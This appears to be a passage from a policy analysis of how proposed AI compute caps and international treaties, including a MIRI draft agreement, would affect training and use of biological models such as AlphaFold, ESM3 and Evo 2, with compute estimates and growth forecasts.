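- In July, the White House adopted a policy against high-risk life sciences research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of biological models, unless an entity of concern is involved, such as a country of concern.
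- On 5 November, it issued standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar molecules. Anyone with federal life sciences funding has to buy from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

Neither policy replaces the biological threshold. The Congressional Research Service also reports that Congress has passed no law giving the government broad powers to regulate AI in the biological sciences. A developer training a successor to Evo 2 could therefore exceed 10^23 operations without triggering a federal reporting requirement.

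### Does compute predict biological risk?

The argument for a low threshold is that it requires little of most researchers and identifies a few models that deserve attention. Hopkins thinks only a very small number of biological models pose risks comparable to those of leading general models and merit government testing. She discusses Evo 2 and ESM3, both far above the 10^23 threshold. Reporting might also encourage developers to test their models more. Among the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment, and more than half of those were leading general language models. Only 1.4% of the other models had any documented safeguards.

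There is some evidence that larger biological models are more capable. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that protein language models had "benefited greatly" from more parameters and compute, and that this made them more relevant to the order. It noted that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed smaller models, including ESM-2 15B, on most benchmarks.

By 2026 Epoch AI was more doubtful about the importance of compute. It saw data as a tighter limit and wrote that compute might matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. The two positions are compatible, since adding compute can improve one family of models even if compute isn't a good way to compare models of different kinds. AlphaFold 2 was a major advance, and its training used about a thirtieth of the threshold compute. EvolutionaryScale's 600-million-parameter ESM C came close to ESM-2 15B with two to four times less compute.

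A model's training data can matter more than how long it trained. According to Epoch AI, the developers of Evo 2 and of the public version of ESM3 excluded certain sequences of viruses and other pathogens from the training data. About 2% of the entries in one major protein database come from viruses, and removing that share of the data would barely change a model's training compute. The model would therefore fall on the same side of a compute threshold with or without those sequences, even though its developers removed them to reduce risk.

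This means the threshold would also apply to some developers who already take precautions. The developers of Evo 2 assessed its risks and tested it before release, which very few developers of smaller biological models do. Encode Justice warned that narrow biological models well below the threshold could be at least as risky as general models above their own threshold. It still supported compute thresholds as probably the best measure available at the time, but wanted the government to revise them twice a year and replace them with something better as soon as possible.

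Compute is also harder to estimate for biological models than for language models because, as Epoch AI notes, biological models vary so much in design. A small laboratory that used the 6ND rule for a design like AlphaFold 2's could unintentionally report far less compute than it used.

Hopkins would choose models for the government to test based on several factors, including compute, the type of biological data, how general the model is, how well it works with other models and how far it can act on its own. Epoch AI adapted its survey categories from a risk index of AI tools for biology produced by two policy research groups, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The categories sort tools by what they do, and one covers the design, prediction and analysis of protein sequences and structures. AlphaFold 2 falls into that category regardless of how much compute it used. Under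 a rule based on a tool's function, structure predictors would therefore have to be assessed on their actual risks, whereas the 10^23 threshold excluded AlphaFold 2 on compute alone.

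## Checking the tools against proposed bans on large training runs

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI, a laboratory could train AlphaFold 2 without approval, would need approval to train AlphaFold 3, and could not train ESM3 or Evo 2 unless an international agency made an exception. A separate limit on chips would apply even to AlphaFold 2's original hardware because of its large memory. A 2023 draft treaty would also ban ESM3 and Evo 2, and would regulate the use of AlphaFold 2. Aguirre's cap appears to be so much higher that it would stop none of these tools. No government has adopted any of the three proposals.

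### Aguirre's caps on training and speed

Aguirre wants governments to prohibit runaway progress toward superintelligence and to manage the powerful general systems that already exist. An earlier version of his essay, *Close the gates* (2023), called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks. The provisional limits usually quoted for the current version are 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running it.

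The cap of 10^27 FLOP would be about 500 times Evo 2's training compute and more than 300,000 times AlphaFold 2's. Even a cap 100 times lower would be about five times Evo 2's training compute. The speed cap equals the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s, while one chip is enough to predict a structure with AlphaFold.

Enforcement could still affect small laboratories. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, and chips that perform a set amount of training before the user needs a new licence. If manufacturers built these features into every AI chip, a biology group might have to renew a licence during a run far below the cap. The disruption would depend on which chips had the features and whether renewal was automatic.

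### The 2023 treaty draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two limits. Above the higher one, 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems. Above the lower one, 10^21 FLOP, anyone developing or using a system would have to show they were following suitable safeguards, such as security requirements, risk assessments or outside audits.

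The ban would cover existing models as well as new ones, because it extends to possession and use. A university with a copy of Evo 2 on its servers would have to delete it.

The central estimate of AlphaFold 2's training compute, 3 × 10^21 FLOP, is three times the lower limit. But if DeepMind's chips ran at only 10% utilisation, the total was 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP and the model would not be regulated. Regulating it would affect many people outside DeepMind, because the lower limit also applies to users. A laboratory that wanted to predict a single structure might have to show that it had safeguards in place. Miotti leaves the details to each government, and a sensible one would ask very little of such users.

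The treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now train most large models mainly with 16-bit numbers, so a literal reading would leave out most of the arithmetic the treaty is meant to limit. The definition doesn't provide the conversion rule needed to count 16-bit operations.

The proposed treaty does not exempt narrow tools. Governments could add their own rules based on a model's field of use, but could not use them to permit a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The developers of a successor to ESM3 would have to wait for the treaty's members, or the proposed international agency, to raise the limit for everyone.

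### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose the same upper limit as Miotti but a lower limit ten times higher. They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP. The Coalition Technical Body would be in charge, overseen by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China.

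According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, these numbers have not changed since November 2025. Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026. The same month, a different group released AI 2040, a plan for slowing the race to superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. In discussion of AI 2040, "Plan S" means a complete halt to gains in AI capabilities, lasting at least three to five years in the version AI 2040's authors like best. Plan S is a rival to AI 2040 and does not revise MIRI's limits. Its duration can't be compared with a model's training compute.

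The table applies each proposal to the central estimates, or to the developers' own figures where they published them.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Aguirre (provisional) | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | Below the cap | Probably regulated | No approval needed |
| OpenFold3, second preview | 3.5 × 10^22 | Below the cap | Regulated | Needs approval |
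| AlphaFold 3 (provisional) | 4 × 10^22 | Below the cap | Regulated | Needs approval |
| ESM-2 15B | 5–9 × 10^22 | Below the cap | Regulated | Needs approval |
| ESM C 6B | 2.37 × 10^23 | Below the cap | Regulated | Needs approval |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Below the cap | Regulated | Needs approval |
| ESM3 98B | 1.07 × 10^24 | Below the cap | Banned | Banned without an exemption |
| Evo 2 40B (provisional) | 2 × 10^24 | Below the cap | Banned | Banned without an exemption |

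AlphaFold 3's place in the last column is fairly certain. Its low estimate, 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, is above the Monitored Threshold, and its high estimate is about one-seventh of the Strict Threshold. xTrimoPGLM-100B's place is less certain, because the hardware method gives an estimate of about 10^24 FLOP, which is where the ban begins.

ESM3's training compute exceeds the ban's threshold by only 7%. EvolutionaryScale could have complied by training the same model on slightly less data, which would probably have made little difference to its quality. Evo 2's developers would have had to cut their training compute by about half.

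### What the MIRI draft counts

Article II of the draft counts the operations a run performs, so idle chip time adds nothing. A developer converts the total into 16-bit operations, compares it with the number of operations in the format used, and reports whichever is higher. Operations on 8-bit numbers therefore count in full. Using 32-bit arithmetic could raise a total, but not enough to bring AlphaFold 2 over 10^22 FLOP, because its chips could have performed at most 7.5 × 10^21 16-bit operations in 11 days and they handle 32-bit numbers more slowly.

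OpenFold performs essentially the same calculation as AlphaFold 2, so training it should also take less than 10^22 FLOP. But a group that estimated the total from chip time alone, assuming 40% utilisation, would get 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP for OpenFold's 44 A100s and conclude that it needed approval. The group could avoid this mistake by counting the operations directly before it started training.

The group would have good reason to be careful, because under Article II, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption would apply to a biology laboratory that miscounted its training compute, however implausible that aim was. The agreement has procedures for clarifying such cases and requires any response to be proportionate, but an honest mistake would still put the group at a disadvantage.

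The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters by a learning method. Making predictions does not adjust parameters, so the compute AlphaFold 2 used to predict 350,000 structures would not count towards its total. The compute a future model used to predict a billion structures would not count either, even though it could exceed the compute used for training.

Some preliminary work does count, because the definition includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", in which developers train many versions of a model to find the best settings. Training four full-size versions of AlphaFold 2 at 3 × 10^21 FLOP each would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A group that treated them as one search would need approval, even though each version alone would be below the limit. It could stay below the limit by comparing smaller or partly trained versions, as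 many developers already do to save money.

A third limit applies to models that existed before the agreement. Any further training of them counts as post-training, which is banned above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues added this limit because developers have already released many powerful models that anyone can download and modify. The limit is fairly generous for biology. A group could adapt Evo 2 with up to 5% of the compute used to train the original, although the group would need approval above 0.5%.

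Under this rule, an adapted model also doesn't inherit the compute of a base model that predates the agreement. If ESM C existed when the agreement took effect, a group building a structure predictor on it would count only the new training. That training would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming the folding part takes as much compute as AlphaFold 3, so it could go ahead with approval.

### Why the limits are so low

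Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So they propose limiting training compute instead, with a wide margin for error.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, and they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A limit that looked safe in 2025 would therefore permit stronger models by the time governments had signed an agreement. Scher and colleagues also want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run it, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

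Monitoring runs as small as 10^22 FLOP has a different purpose. Scher and colleagues write that models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Requiring approval would let the agency see which methods developers were using, test the resulting models and notice if small runs began to produce more capable ones. Hobbyists would be unlikely to reach 10^22 FLOP by accident, since it takes about a week on 16 H100s under favourable assumptions.

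All of these reasons concern general models. A threefold yearly gain in language-model training does not make a structure predictor more likely to lead to superintelligence. The low limits affect biology because they are based on the amount of arithmetic, regardless of its purpose, and the draft relies on exemptions to correct this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up some beneficial AI, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

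### The limit on chips

The training limits would be hard to enforce if people could keep large clusters secret. Article V therefore requires every "covered chip cluster" to be in a facility that governments have declared and inspectors can visit. A cluster is covered if it has more computing speed (15,824 trillion FLOP/s) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

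AlphaFold 2's 64 TPU v3 chips have a combined speed of 7,872 trillion FLOP/s:

7,872 ÷ 989 ≈ 8 H100-equivalents

The cluster has half the permitted computing speed, but its 64 chips have 32 gigabytes of memory each, or 2,048 gigabytes in total, well over the limit of 1,280. DeepMind would have had to use a declared facility or train on only 40 of the chips, which would have taken about 18 days instead of 11.

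The table gives the same calculation for other runs. Some entries are ranges because the A100 comes with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and the V100 with 16 or 32. The last column shows how long the same training would take on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Run | Hardware | H100-equivalents by speed | Memory (GB) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 64 TPU v3 chips | 8 | 2,048 | 5.5 days |
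| OpenFold, first full run | 44 A100s | 14 | 1,760–3,520 | 5.5 days |
| AlphaFold 3 (provisional) | 256 A100s | 81 | 10,240–20,480 | 73 days |
| OpenFold3, second preview | 256 H100s | 256 | 20,480 | 64 days |
| ESM-2 15B (provisional) | 512 V100s | 65 | 8,192–16,384 | 91–165 days |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 768 A100s | 242 | 30,720–61,440 | 3 years |

Training ESM3 on 16 H100s would take more than five years, and training Evo 2 would take about ten. The rule is meant to make training so slow that nobody would attempt it this way. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need two years to reach the Strict Threshold, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

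The times for structure predictors are too optimistic, because these networks use H100s so inefficiently. NVIDIA timed a full OpenFold run at about 24,600 A100-hours. Zhu and colleagues found that an H100 completes the standard training step 1.66 times as fast as an A100:

24,600 ÷ 1.66 ÷ 16 ≈ 930 hours, or 39 days

With the faster software, training AlphaFold 2 on 16 H100s would take about 17 days. A laboratory with those chips could train it from scratch about nine to 21 times a year without telling anyone. AlphaFold 3 would take more than six months on the same chips if it gained as little from newer hardware as AlphaFold 2 did. The laboratory would need approval to train AlphaFold 3, wherever it did so.

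The memory limit is a particular problem for older equipment. Seventeen A100s with 80 gigabytes each exceed it, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues describe the limit by speed alone, so they may not have intended to cover such small clusters. They say the memory limit is meant to stop people from spreading a prohibited run across many small sites.

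Chips also count together if they are close to each other. One example in Article II is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. Three research groups that each bought one of these servers would jointly own a covered cluster, even if they never worked together. Their university would have to register the building as a monitored facility or move some of the chips.

The rule applies regardless of how the chips are used. Structural biologists also use GPUs to process electron microscope images and to simulate how molecules move, so a department with a large enough cluster would have to declare it even if it never trained a model.

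### What a structural biology group would have to do

A group retraining AlphaFold 2 could buy up to 16 H100s and start work. It could also rent more chips from a cloud company. The company's data centre would be under inspection, but the group's run would need no approval if it stayed below 10^22 FLOP. The operator might have to declare the job to inspectors, who could rerun part of it to check the declaration.

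The group would need a data centre where the connections between chips had not been slowed. Inspectors may slow them because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. A data centre with slowed connections would be useless for training AlphaFold, however many chips it had.

For a model the size of AlphaFold 3, Article IV sets out a longer process:

1. The group would send the agency all of its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
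2. It would give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. This would be easy with structures from the public Protein Data Bank. A drug company training on its own unpublished structures would have more to lose, though the staff could not take copies away.
3. It would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who were physically at the facility. Either side could refuse or demand changes, and Article IV sets no deadline for a decision.
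4. During the run, it could make only small changes that the agency had approved in advance, and would report each one. It would hand over copies of the model on request.
5. The agency could pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could also pause a whole class of runs, so a problem with one group's model could hold up everyone else's.

The fourth step fits badly with how academic groups work. If OpenFold had been trained at AlphaFold 3's scale, Ahdritz and colleagues could not have extended the training to make up for their data-loading error unless the agency had approved such a change in advance. Otherwise, they would have had to stop and wait for permission while paying to rent the chips.

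A well-staffed company such as DeepMind, which has lawyers and whose parent company owns the data centres, could manage these requirements. For a university group with two or three people writing code, the inspection could take longer than the training. The United States and China also compete in biotechnology, and under the draft each could delay the other's laboratories. An inspector could refuse approval without having to show that the model was dangerous.

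Members of the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it. Scientists in those countries could still rent chips located in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else.

### Carve-outs and the whitelist

Article IV lets the agency authorise "carveouts" for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. The agency could either permit runs above 10^24 FLOP under its supervision or approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP by default unless it found a problem. Default approval would remove much of the delay for AlphaFold 3, while a supervised run is the only way anyone could train another ESM3 or Evo 2 at full size.

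The agency "may" authorise these exemptions but is not required to, and either the United States or China could veto one. Biology is not on the list by name. There is a good case that a model for designing drugs is medical technology, but a weaker one for a structure predictor that biologists use mainly for basic research. MIRI describes the exemptions as covering specialised runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes".

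Evo 2 would probably be the hardest tool to justify to the agency. Its training compute is about twice the limit, and its training on DNA makes it more relevant to biological weapons, which Scher and colleagues list among the risks of AI. Its developers removed certain viruses from the training data, which might persuade the agency. AlphaFold 3 would be easier to defend on these grounds and would need only ordinary approval.

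An older proposal might have exempted all of these models. In his 2023 opinion piece *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky wrote that he might make a single exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, provided it did not learn from internet text or reach the point of talking or planning. AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2 all seem to meet those conditions, and the exception had no size limit. But Yudkowsky said he would drop it at once if it complicated the ban. Under the MIRI draft, an exemption for biology depends on an agency's decision, but the power to grant one is at least written into the text.

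A run that gets an exemption might still be limited to techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agency maintains. The whitelist applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP, and Article IV doesn't say that exempt runs can ignore it. The draft defines training methods broadly, to include a model's architecture, the way developers prepare and generate data, and how they divide work between chips.

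AlphaFold 2 would have been small enough to avoid the whitelist. Much of its success came from new methods that the list might not have covered, including the step that compares positions in a protein three at a time. AlphaFold 3 added a diffusion module that places atoms directly. Diffusion was already common in image models, so the general technique might have been on the list, but the way DeepMind connected it to the rest of the network would probably have needed a separate decision.

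Scher and colleagues write that inspectors would treat a novel method in a mid-sized training run as evidence of forbidden research. A group would therefore have to get an untested idea onto the list of permitted methods before including it in such a run.

The whitelist does not apply below 10^22 FLOP, so a group could test a new design on a small run and submit the results to the agency as evidence. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 3% of its training time. If a model like AlphaFold 3 learned as quickly, 3% of its training would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the threshold. The group would still have to wait for the agency's decision, and competitors might see its method before it had finished the full model.

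### Restrictions on research

Unlike the whitelist, the research restrictions in Article VIII do not depend on the size of a run, so they could apply to an idea that someone had tested on a single chip or had only written down.

Article VIII restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Research on specific applications, including drug discovery, "is permitted and encouraged". This wording plainly allows a better method for predicting protein structures.

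The difficulty is with methods that are useful for both proteins and other things. Article VIII restricts improvements that would greatly strengthen general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation it needs. The commentary goes further, stating that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Several protein modelling projects have that aim. Zhu and colleagues sped up training for AlphaFold 2, La and colleagues did the same for AlphaFold 3, and Martínez and colleagues tried to train a protein language model more cheaply.

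The language model would be the most likely to pass, because its developers applied known methods from text models to a new subject. The two AlphaFold projects are harder to classify. Some of their improvements depend on AlphaFold's unusual tables, but others could help any model that spends too much time moving data. They would probably pass under the article, since they target a narrow tool and the gains were modest, but they might not pass under the commentary.

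Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for wanting broad restrictions. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed to train language models by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers at Google first presented the transformer as a way to translate between languages, a fairly narrow task, so a rule that ignored every invention made for a narrow purpose would have missed it. AlphaFold's developers could make a similar discovery, though a method that relies on the geometry of three points in space seems unlikely to improve language models.

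The agency would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which scientists could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited", which they could not conduct, publish, teach or fund. A biologist who was unsure could ask the agency's research division where the line was. People whose work was near the line might have to give interviews about it, and some organisations would have auditors on site. DeepMind would be an obvious candidate because it employs the AlphaFold team and also trains general models. An independent protein laboratory would probably attract less attention.

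The limits on chip research are firmer, because Article VIII restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, whatever they are for. Structural biologists would have to keep using roughly the present generation of hardware, so they could not count on new chips to shorten the times in the table above.

### Running the tools that already exist

The MIRI draft would leave most of AlphaFold's present benefits in place, because its training limits do not apply to running a finished model. Scher and colleagues state that they want to preserve access to current, safe applications. A laboratory with a few chips could keep predicting structures with AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 without approval or monitoring. It could also run its existing copy of Evo 2, although nobody could train that model again without an exemption.

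Large prediction projects would need a monitored facility because of the hardware they use. Predicting 1.1 billion structures with AlphaFold 2, the number in Biohub's atlas, would take between 2 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 operations, or one to ten years on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation. A data centre could do it much faster, and the operations would not count towards either training limit. Slow connections between chips would not be an obstacle, since each chip can work on its own protein.

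If inspectors could not tell whether a facility's chips were training a forbidden model, Article VII would require the operator to switch them off. That might interrupt a permitted biology project in the same building. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to verify how chips are used, but they expect that until the monitoring technology matures, facilities would probably need continuous on-site monitoring or have to shut their chips off.

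Miotti's treaty would be much harsher on existing tools than the MIRI draft. Users of AlphaFold 3 would have to follow safeguards, and users of ESM3 and Evo 2 would have to stop on the day the treaty took effect. The MIRI draft would let biologists keep using the models they had while they waited for permission to build better ones, so the loss would come later and be harder to see.

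## How the margin changes as models grow and limits fall

Structure predictors tend to use more training compute each year, and a cap meant to hold back general AI might have to fall each year to keep working. At Epoch AI's central growth rate, a successor to AlphaFold 3 would reach 10^24 FLOP around 2028 and 10^25 around 2031. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would drop to AlphaFold 3's training compute in about three years and to AlphaFold 2's in a little over five. These dates are rough because the growth rates come from a small number of models, and the largest known biological models have already fallen behind the trend.

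### Turning a gap into years

If training compute grows by the same factor every year, the time left before it reaches a limit is:

years = log(limit ÷ current compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

AlphaFold 3's central estimate of 4 × 10^22 FLOP is 25 times below 10^24. With growth of 2.2 times a year, the gap closes in log 25 ÷ log 2.2, or about 4.1 years. Each factor of ten takes 2.9 years at that rate, so errors in the compute estimate matter less than they might seem to. If AlphaFold 3 took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, its highest estimate, every date would come about 19 months earlier, but an error in the growth rate would matter more.

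### Epoch AI's growth rates

Epoch AI measured growth separately for protein and DNA language models and for specialised models. Of the 163 models with compute estimates, 66 were language models and 97 were specialised. Epoch AI kept only those that ranked among the top four in their group at release, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones.

In both groups compute grew quickly at first and then more slowly, with the change around May 2021 for language models and May 2022 for specialised models. Since then, language models have grown about 3.7 times a year and specialised models about 2.2 times. The result depends on how many models Epoch AI keeps at each date:

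| Models kept | Language models, growth per year | Specialised models, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest only | 4.0 (2.0–7.5) | 2.3 (1.3–4.4) |
| Four largest | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.2 (1.1–7.4) |
| Ten largest | 2.7 (0.7–8.3) | 4.3 (0.3–22) |

A factor below 1 would mean that compute was shrinking, so the ten-model version does not rule out a decline in either group. The slowdown is also uncertain. Epoch AI compared a straight trend line with a bent one, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. The bent line scored better for both groups, but the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero in both cases. Epoch AI doubts that missing models explain the slowdown, since very large models usually attract attention. Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced the dataset for Epoch AI in 2025, describe a similar slowdown in the size of training datasets.

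Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown by a factor of eight to ten each year over the previous six years. xTrimoPGLM-100B finished training in June 2023 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If compute had grown ninefold a year from there, a model would have passed 10^25 FLOP by late 2024 and 10^26 by late 2025, but no known biological model has reached either level.

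### When the models would reach each limit

The table applies the newer rates to AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, and ESM3, announced the following month. The ends of each range use the slowest and fastest growth rates in Epoch AI's intervals for the four largest models.

| Limit (FLOP) | From AlphaFold 3, at 2.2 times a year | Range | From ESM3, at 3.7 times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
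| 10^23 | 1.2 years (mid-2025) | 0.5–10 years | Already above | – |
| 10^24 | 4.1 years (mid-2028) | 1.6–34 years | Already above | – |
| 10^25 | 7.0 years (mid-2031) | 2.8–58 years | 1.7 years (early 2026) | 1.2–3.2 years |
| 10^26 | 9.9 years (2034) | 3.9–82 years | 3.5 years (late 2027) | 2.5–6.5 years |

The ESM3 forecast was too high. Epoch AI's 2026 survey still puts the largest biological runs at around 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2 was close to the trend when it came out in February 2025, using about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP compared with a predicted 2.5 × 10^24. No biological model released since then is publicly known to have used more compute. By October 2026 the trend would have reached about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly ten times Evo 2's total.

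The forecast was too high partly because it started from ESM3, a record-breaking model. A forecast that starts from a record will usually be higher than one that starts from the fitted line. Growth may also have slowed again, or a company may have trained a larger model without publishing it. One missed forecast can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is a reason not to assume that training compute will reliably grow 3.7 times a year.

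Training compute could also jump suddenly. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that Meta and Google DeepMind regularly trained models for other purposes with ten or a hundred times as much compute as they used for their protein models. Either company could take a biological model past 10^25 FLOP in one project.

The AlphaFold 3 forecast has been more accurate so far, though the evidence is rough. It predicts a specialised model trained with about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP by July 2026. That month, Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, an open model similar in design to AlphaFold 3, with *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). OpenDDE processed about 2 × 10^10 tokens in training, close to the 1.7 × 10^10 in the OpenFold3 schedule based on AlphaFold 3's settings. Its developers tripled the number of values the main module stores for each pair of positions (its width),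 which they say increased that module's compute about ninefold.

If the module accounted for between half and nearly all of AlphaFold 3's arithmetic, training OpenDDE took five to nine times as much compute as AlphaFold 3, or 2–3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the low estimate for AlphaFold 3, the bottom of that range falls to 7 × 10^22 FLOP. OpenDDE therefore probably passed the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the revoked US order set for biological sequence models.

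The developers measure training compute as tokens multiplied by parameters, which gives 1.33 × 10^19. This is not a count of operations, and multiplying it by six, as in the 6ND rule, would still give a count thousands of times too low.

The 2.2 growth rate may be too low for future structure predictors built on language models, as ESMFold2 is, because the training compute of language models is growing faster.

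### Whether larger structure predictors work better

Developers have little reason to pay for larger training runs unless accuracy improves. Larger runs did improve accuracy in several recent projects, but the gains shrank with each increase in scale.

The clearest test is *SeedFold* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, because the same team trained one model at different sizes. Widening the main module from 128 to 256 values per pair improved accuracy substantially, and widening it again to 512 helped less. Adding layers helped less than adding width. The developers attribute this to recycling, which already runs the network's layers repeatedly and so makes it behave like a much deeper network.

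The widest version ran at 0.06 training steps per second, compared with 0.15 for the narrowest. It was four times as wide, but each step took only 2.5 times as long, even though some of the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. Wider models probably use chip capacity that AlphaFold-style networks normally leave idle, so training compute could grow faster than spending.

*SimpleFold* (2025) describes a simpler design in sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models did better when they also had larger training budgets, and accuracy tended to rise as the developers added structures, including predicted ones, to the training data.

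OpenDDE's developers compared their model with AlphaFold 3, ESMFold2, SeedFold and two versions of another open model, Protenix, on predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Accuracy rose with estimated training scale, but by less at each step. This comparison is weaker evidence than SeedFold's test because the models also differ in design and data, and the developers acknowledge that scale alone does not explain the differences in accuracy. On a set of recent structures that the developers selected, OpenDDE found an acceptable answer for 66.4% of antibody interfaces, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2 and 50.0% for the first version of Protenix.

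They also improved results without more training by generating more candidate structures and choosing the one the model ranked highest. On one test, the share of high-quality predictions rose from about 28% with one random starting point to about 34% with many. Limits on training compute don't cover this extra computation, so a laboratory near a cap could still gain some accuracy by running its existing model more often.

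Supporters of scaling see the recent results as a turning point. Latent Space's *ESM*, a write-up of an interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, argues that ordinary language-model designs can beat specialised models on some of the hardest protein problems if they are trained on enough varied sequences. It also notes that Biohub's training data included AlphaFold 2's predictions, so the language-model approach still depends partly on a specialised model.

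couteiral, a structural biology researcher who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, is more doubtful in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. He thinks progress has slowed since AlphaFold 2 despite far more investment, and that the root cause is the models' excessive reliance on evolutionary patterns in related sequences, rather than compute or data. Drug molecules have no evolutionary history, so those patterns are of little use for predicting how a drug sits in a protein.

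In one experiment he describes, researchers altered a protein's binding pocket so that the molecule it normally holds should no longer fit. Four leading models, including AlphaFold 3, still placed the molecule there. If he is right, developers will need new methods more than larger training runs, and the margin below a cap could last longer than the growth rates suggest. However, the gains reported for OpenDDE are in antibodies, which also provide little evolutionary information.

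### Scarce structures and possible substitutes

Training compute can grow only if developers make the model larger, train on more data or repeat the data they have. Laboratory structures accumulate slowly. The Protein Data Bank grew by 6.5% between 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. It released 17,589 structures in 2025 and ended the year with 247,287, according to *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* from RCSB PDB, the archive's American partner. That is growth of about 7.7%, which would double the number of structures in a little over nine years. RCSB PDB reports that the archive passed 250,000 structures in February 2026.

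If the training compute of specialised models grows 2.2 times a year, it would double in less than 11 months. New laboratory structures cannot account for much of that growth, so nearly all of it has to come from larger models, repeated training or other data. The supply of useful new structures is smaller than the totals imply because many entries are near-duplicates of proteins already in the archive, as couteiral points out.

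Protein sequences are much more plentiful, but the known ones contain only about 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with ESM3's 98 billion parameters would need to process 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, or about 12 passes over every known sequence. Developers could train a larger model instead, but they would still be using the same proteins. This supports Epoch AI's judgement that the supply and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does.

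There are four main ways around the shortage.

SeedFold trained on 26.5 million samples, 147 times the size of its experimental set, and more than 23 million of them were structures that AlphaFold 2's network predicted for sequences from environmental samples. At the rates used earlier for AlphaFold 2's predictions, making these structures took between 4 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A broad rule might add that compute to SeedFold's total. SeedFold still drew half of its training examples from laboratory structures, presumably because predictions contain the errors of the model that made them. The supply of predictions can grow much further, since Biohub (2026) has released 1.1 billion. Epoch AI warned in 2024 that growth could slow once developers had used up the opportunities for synthetic data.

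Some models learn from physics simulations of how proteins move. Developers can produce more of this data with more compute, but the simulations use approximate energy formulas, and the models reproduce the formulas' errors, according to couteiral.

OpenBind, a project at the UK's national synchrotron, plans to determine a couple of thousand structures of proteins bound to small molecules each week at full scale. That would be around 100,000 a year, almost six times what the Protein Data Bank released in 2025. Many would probably show the same proteins with different molecules, so the variety of the data would grow less than the number of structures. The project still has to reach that pace and keep its funding.

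Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, says its IsoDDE model roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. The company has published little about the model's design, and its training compute is unknown. Couteiral writes that outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain comes from private data. The company has raised more than $2 billion, so it could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP even at ten times Epoch AI's estimated cost for 10^24. Couteiral expects such companies to share less in future, which would make public compute records a less reliable guide to how close the largest models are to a limit.

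### A cap that falls every year

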